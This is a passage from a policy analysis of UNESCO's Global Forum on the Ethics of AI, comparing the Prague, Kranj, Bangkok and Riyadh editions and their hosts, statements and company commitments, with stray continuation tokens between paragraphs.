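Ministers in Prague had little to take stock of. UNESCO launched the RAM and the EIA that day and planned to pilot them in 2023, so no country had a finished readiness report to discuss. UNESCO expected its observatory to start work in the first half of 2023, and the first round of formal reports was even further off. Ministers could describe what their own governments were doing, but they had no common set of facts for comparing countries.

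Colombia, Ecuador, Mexico and Morocco had begun setting up bodies such as national steering committees to oversee pilots of the tools, and Latin American and Caribbean governments were forming a regional council with support from CAF, a development bank. Of the four countries, only Ecuador is on Inria Chile's list for Prague, though a proper review of progress would have needed accounts from the other three as well.

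Some accounts of the meeting make it sound more like a review. Digitalna koalicija wrote that the Forum "took stock of the national efforts" and identified the best regulatory practices, and GoodAI wrote that it assessed the implementation of AI governance to date. Neither named a country that was doing well or badly, or explained how the best practices were chosen. They may have been repeating the organisers' publicity. ActuIA's preview and the Czech ministry's report afterwards use almost the same phrase about building a "strong international coalition".

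Marek Havrda, the Czech deputy minister for European affairs, described the Forum more modestly, saying it had enabled "the sharing of concrete practices between ministers and experts from several continents". His description better fits the programme and the European Commission's event notice, *Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which advertised a discussion of how the Recommendation could guide "our domestic digital agendas".

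UNESCO had already described the purpose of both the May 2021 dialogue and the June 2022 session as "taking stock of where we are and how to move forward". In May 2021 there was no adopted Recommendation to implement, so the phrase can only have meant a general discussion of the state of AI ethics. In Prague it probably meant much the same, plus some early examples from the governments that attended.

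## How the Forum's purpose changed, 2023 to 2026

On 30 March 2023, three months after the Prague Forum, UNESCO called on governments to apply the Recommendation immediately. It also promised to present a progress report at the next Forum, planned for Slovenia that December. This was the first time UNESCO had linked the Forum to a specific report.

### An answer to the pause letter

More than 1,000 people in the technology industry had just asked for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In Ghana News Agency's *UNESCO calls for stronger ethical rules for artificial intelligence*, the German news agency dpa described UNESCO's call as a reaction to that appeal. UNESCO neither backed nor rejected a pause. In a statement reproduced in Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Calls on Governments to Implement Global Ethical Framework on Artificial Intelligence*, Azoulay called stronger ethical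 rules for AI "the challenge of our time". She said the Recommendation already set the right framework and governments now had to write their own strategies and regulations.

This was a sensible line for an agency that cannot tell companies to stop training models but has a text that 193 governments have adopted. But UNESCO overstated what a voluntary text could do when it wrote that the Recommendation "provides all the necessary safeguards" (reprinted in Coordinates as *UNESCO calls on all Governments to implement Global Ethical Framework without delay*, 2023). It also wrote that industry self-regulation was "clearly not sufficient" to prevent ethical harms.

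More than 40 countries were already working with UNESCO on national checks and balances for AI. UNESCO did not say whether the progress report would cover those countries, all its member states or only its own programme. The second Forum was then postponed to February 2024, and it is unclear whether UNESCO presented the report there or anywhere else. UNESCO would have had little information for a report by then, because the first round of formal reporting by governments seems to have begun only later that year.

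### Kranj and the company commitments

The best-known result of the Kranj Forum was a letter in which eight companies promised to apply the Recommendation: GSMA (a trade body for mobile operators), INNIT, Lenovo, LG AI Research, Mastercard, Microsoft, Salesforce and Telefónica. In UNESCO's press release, Azoulay said this was "the same concrete commitment" that states had made in 2021, and asked other technology companies to follow. The Forum had become a place to recruit supporters outside government, a purpose that had hardly featured in the 2022 plans.

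UNESCO has no power to penalise a company that breaks its promise under the agreement, though the company might be embarrassed. UNESCO therefore put it too strongly when it wrote that the agreement "compels" the companies to play their full part in guaranteeing human rights as they design, develop, buy and sell AI.

The best argument against relying on such promises is UNESCO's own statement of March 2023 that self-regulation is not enough, which also applies to a letter that companies sign voluntarily. Azoulay argued for the letter by saying that an alliance between the public and private sectors was "critical to building AI for the common good". The two positions are compatible as long as the commitments supplement national laws, but they would conflict if a government used the signatures as a reason to delay legislation.

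The letter also had few signatories. Microsoft signed it, but OpenAI, Google and Meta did not, so the letter did little to address the concentration of power that had worried Ramos.

UNESCO also launched its AI ethics observatory in Kranj, at least seven months later than planned. This was probably more important for monitoring than the letter. The observatory gave UNESCO a permanent place to keep its evidence on countries, so the Forum, whose editions have so far been more than a year apart, was less needed for that purpose.

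UNESCO named the emphasis on stronger national regulatory frameworks and institutions as one of the main outcomes. Participants discussed aligning national policies with the Recommendation and the EU's emerging law, much as they had in Prague. Simona-Mirela Miculescu, the President of UNESCO's General Conference, attended along with Ramos and Slovenia's digital minister, Emilija Stojmenova Duh. Although the General Conference considers governments' formal reports, nothing suggests that Miculescu went to Kranj to examine any.

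### Bangkok and the exchange of experience

Some publicity for the Bangkok Forum made it sound like a review. Digital Watch's *Global Forum on the Ethics of AI 2025* said the Forum would "assess progress" since 2021. UNESCO was more careful. Its event text, which GCED Clearinghouse reproduced, said that readiness assessments in over 60 countries would frame and inform the exchanges between officials, experts and business leaders.

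This was still an advance on Prague, where no country had a finished assessment to discuss. Officials in Bangkok could start from evidence that others had helped collect. But UNESCO did not promise to judge how well each country had done.

The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), a government agency, presented its experience building the country's AI sector and forming partnerships at home and abroad, according to Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Showcases Its Experience in Building AI Ecosystem*. Other governments may have picked up useful ideas, but a government presenting its own record will naturally choose its successes, so the audience learns less about what went wrong.

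A smaller meeting may have been more useful. According to a notice from Luxembourg's data protection authority (CNPD, 2025), the head of its AI department, Sadia Berdaï, attended a closed session of UNESCO's new Global Network of AI Supervisory Authorities on 24 June. The session covered the network's aims and the benefits of joining, and existing members discussed their priorities. Supervisory authorities have powers at home that UNESCO lacks, and a network can keep working between Forums. But the session seems to have been mostly about setting up the network, so it is too early to judge the network by its results.

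Researchers had their own workshop. UNESCO and IRCAI, an AI research centre in Slovenia, issued a worldwide call for papers, invited 36 authors to Bangkok and named 12 papers the best of the Forum. IRCAI announced that the first-prize winners included Danxia Chen's comparison of AI ethics policies across countries and Yomna Ahmed Shawky Omran's paper on Egypt's approach to governing AI. The 36 abstracts appeared in official proceedings, according to IRCAI's *UNESCO publishes official proceedings from the Global Forum* (2026).

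Chen's study comes closest to a comparative review of anything in the accounts of the Bangkok Forum. But it was one researcher's work, and researchers choose which countries and questions to study. UNESCO can learn a lot about particular policies from a collection of good papers, but those papers may not cover its members systematically.

Scholars, civil society groups, indigenous leaders and young people also met at two linked side events, one on ethical AI at a time of global insecurity and the other on governance in Asia and the Pacific. They published their views in a joint outcome document, BRIDGES's *Seeding Ethical AI Stewardship for Shared Global Futures*, but it is unclear whether ministers responded to it.

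Attendance is a poor guide to how much of UNESCO's membership took part. Pattaya Mail's *Thailand hosts 3rd UNESCO Global Forum on AI Ethics at Centara Grand* reported representatives from over 104 countries. That figure can't be compared directly with the 13 governments listed for Prague, because a country's representatives may include researchers and companies.

### Riyadh and the choice of host

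The fourth Forum ran from 14 to 17 September 2026, as part of Saudi Arabia's Global AI Week and alongside the country's own AI summit. Sources disagree about UNESCO's formal role. The event notice, DevelopmentAid's *The 4th Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, names UNESCO and Saudi Arabia as co-hosts, as does Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026). But Xinhua's Arabic service reported that SDAIA organised the Forum, with UNESCO as a partner, and Ajel News' *Riyadh to host UNESCO-backed Global Forum on AI Ethics in September* (2026) described UNESCO as the patron, the role it had in Prague. Co-hosting is probably the best description, and it implies more responsibility for what happens at the meeting than patronage does.

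Reports describe the attendance differently. Before the event, the Saudi Press Agency announced in Riyadh Daily's *Riyadh Hosts UNESCO Global Forum on AI Ethics* that 194 countries would take part. Xinhua's Chinese report says only that all 194 member states received invitations. The Arabic report gives 1,200 participants, over 100 speakers and more than 30 sessions and workshops.

At the opening, SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, listed what Saudi Arabia had done. It adopted a data protection law in 2021 and AI ethics principles in 2022, and introduced a national framework for managing AI risks in 2026. It had also taught the basics of AI to more than a million people. Alghamdi was describing the government's own record at an event it was hosting, though a review could start from a list like this.

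Alghamdi also argued that countries should follow common principles while fitting their policies to national priorities and cultures. The Recommendation gives governments similar freedom, which makes their progress harder to compare.

Saudi ministers spoke openly about the prestige of hosting. The culture minister, Prince Bader bin Abdullah bin Farhan, said hosting reflected the Kingdom's "advanced position on the international stage", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UNESCO AI Ethics Forum Highlights Saudi Arabia’s Global Standing, Culture Minister Says*. UNESCO had already praised the country in a readiness report published in December 2024, which called Saudi achievements "a global benchmark", according to the Saudi Press Agency in Arab News' *Saudi Arabia praised by UNESCO for achievements in artificial intelligence* (2024). That phrase is hard to reconcile with UNESCO's insistence that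 readiness reviews do not rank countries.

UNESCO had planned from the start to move the Forum between countries, and none of this shows that it chose Saudi Arabia as a reward. But UNESCO would find it awkward to publicly criticise a government it relied on to host the meeting, as it would have with the Czech Republic, Slovenia and Thailand. A serious review would have to take place somewhere the host had no say over the findings.

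### The ministers' statement

The main political result in Riyadh was a joint statement, which followed a closed ministerial meeting on 15 September. More than 60 ministers and international representatives attended the Forum. The statement itself came from Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and the International Center for AI Research and Ethics (ICAIRE), a Riyadh centre under UNESCO's auspices, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, UNESCO, ICAIRE Call for Stronger International Cooperation on AI Ethics* (2026). Alghamdi, who chairs ICAIRE's board, co-chaired the ministerial meeting for Saudi Arabia with Åsa Regnér, UNESCO's Deputy Director-General.

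The fullest summary of the statement is in allAfrica's *Une déclaration internationale appelle à un déploiement 'éthique, sûr et durable'* (2026), a report from Senegal's press agency. The statement endorses the Recommendation as a common framework, supports mutual learning, and calls for UNESCO to give member states more help with national strategies. It also calls for particular attention to developing countries, especially in Africa, and to unequal access to AI infrastructure. These aims are reasonable, and the attention to Africa is welcome because the poorest countries had so small a part in the first Forum. But the summary includes no targets, deadlines or way to check what governments do next.

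The Riyadh Forum did include stocktaking, in its research workshop. The workshop's call for abstracts, IRCAI's *Global Forum on the Ethics of AI (GFEAI) 2026* (2026), described the Recommendation's fifth anniversary as an opportunity to "take stock of the global progress" in implementing it, but the call was addressed to researchers rather than ministers.

### Overlap with the UN's Global Dialogue

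By the time ministers met in Riyadh, the United Nations had started a larger meeting on AI than the Forum. It held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. About 4,000 people from more than 170 countries attended, including technical experts and people from governments, civil society and companies, according to FES's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told them that "an experiment is being run on our own societies" without a plan or consent, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*.

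The two events bring together similar people to discuss similar subjects, and UNESCO helps to run both. *Setting the Scene*, the United Nations' transcript of the opening, lists UNESCO's Director-General, the head of the ITU and the UN's technology envoy among the heads of the Dialogue's joint secretariat. UNESCO's role in both events at least makes them easier to coordinate. It also makes it reasonable to ask what the smaller one adds, since the Recommendation commits UNESCO to avoiding duplication.

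According to Xinhua's Chinese report, Regnér said in her opening speech in Riyadh that the Dialogue had stressed the need for cooperation and for every country to have a voice in governing AI. She said the Forum's purpose was to discuss how to turn this shared vision into practical action.

That division of labour is sensible, and UNESCO is well placed for it because it has the Recommendation, the readiness reviews and staff who work with individual governments. The Riyadh statement is weak evidence that the division works in practice, because most of its requests could equally have been made in Geneva. The network of supervisory authorities is a better example of something practical the Forum can offer.

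### The four editions compared

| Edition | Host | UNESCO's formal role | Reviewing states' progress | Exchanging experience | Winning commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prague, 2022 | Czech Republic | Patron | General stocktaking; no finished readiness reviews | Ministers and experts shared practices | None known |
| Kranj, 2024 | Slovenia | Unclear, though UNESCO called the Forum its own | Progress report promised; unclear whether it appeared | Talks on national rules and institutions | Letter from eight companies |
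| Bangkok, 2025 | Thailand | Organiser, in a Saudi account | Readiness reviews informed the talks; no known verdicts on countries | Country presentations, regulators' network, research workshop | None known |
| Riyadh, 2026 | Saudi Arabia | Co-host, though some reports say partner or patron | Research workshop invited to take stock | Ministerial meeting and more than 30 sessions | Joint statement, with no targets in the published summary |

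Exchange is the only one of the three functions with clear evidence at every edition. Nothing as specific has followed the company letter. Evidence about countries has improved since 2022, but mainly because of the readiness reviews, which take place outside the Forum.

### After Azoulay and Ramos

Azoulay's second and last term ended in November 2025, and Khaled El-Enany succeeded her. Ramos has also left UNESCO. The Forum's stated purpose barely changed. UNESCO's event text for Bangkok described it as a key platform to "foster the implementation" of the Recommendation, and the notice for Riyadh described it as a key platform to "advance the implementation". Both also mention sharing knowledge and experience between countries.

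El-Enany's tone was a little different from Azoulay's. In 2023 Azoulay told governments that it was high time to act. According to Riyadh Daily's *UNESCO Director-General Values Partnership with Saudi Arabia*, El-Enany said that countries were increasingly turning the Recommendation's principles into policies and institutions, and called the Riyadh Forum a chance to "galvanize international cooperation". He was thanking a host at the time, so the difference may not mean much.

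The United States' withdrawal from UNESCO may matter more in the long run. The country rejoined in 2023, but announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of December 2026. It was still a member during the Riyadh Forum, and any effect on the Forum so far is hard to identify. The EU has helped to fund the event since 2024 and host governments share the work, which should give it some protection from cuts to UNESCO's budget. American participation would be harder to replace, because many of the leading AI companies are American and their government will no longer be a member of the organisation asking them to apply the Recommendation.
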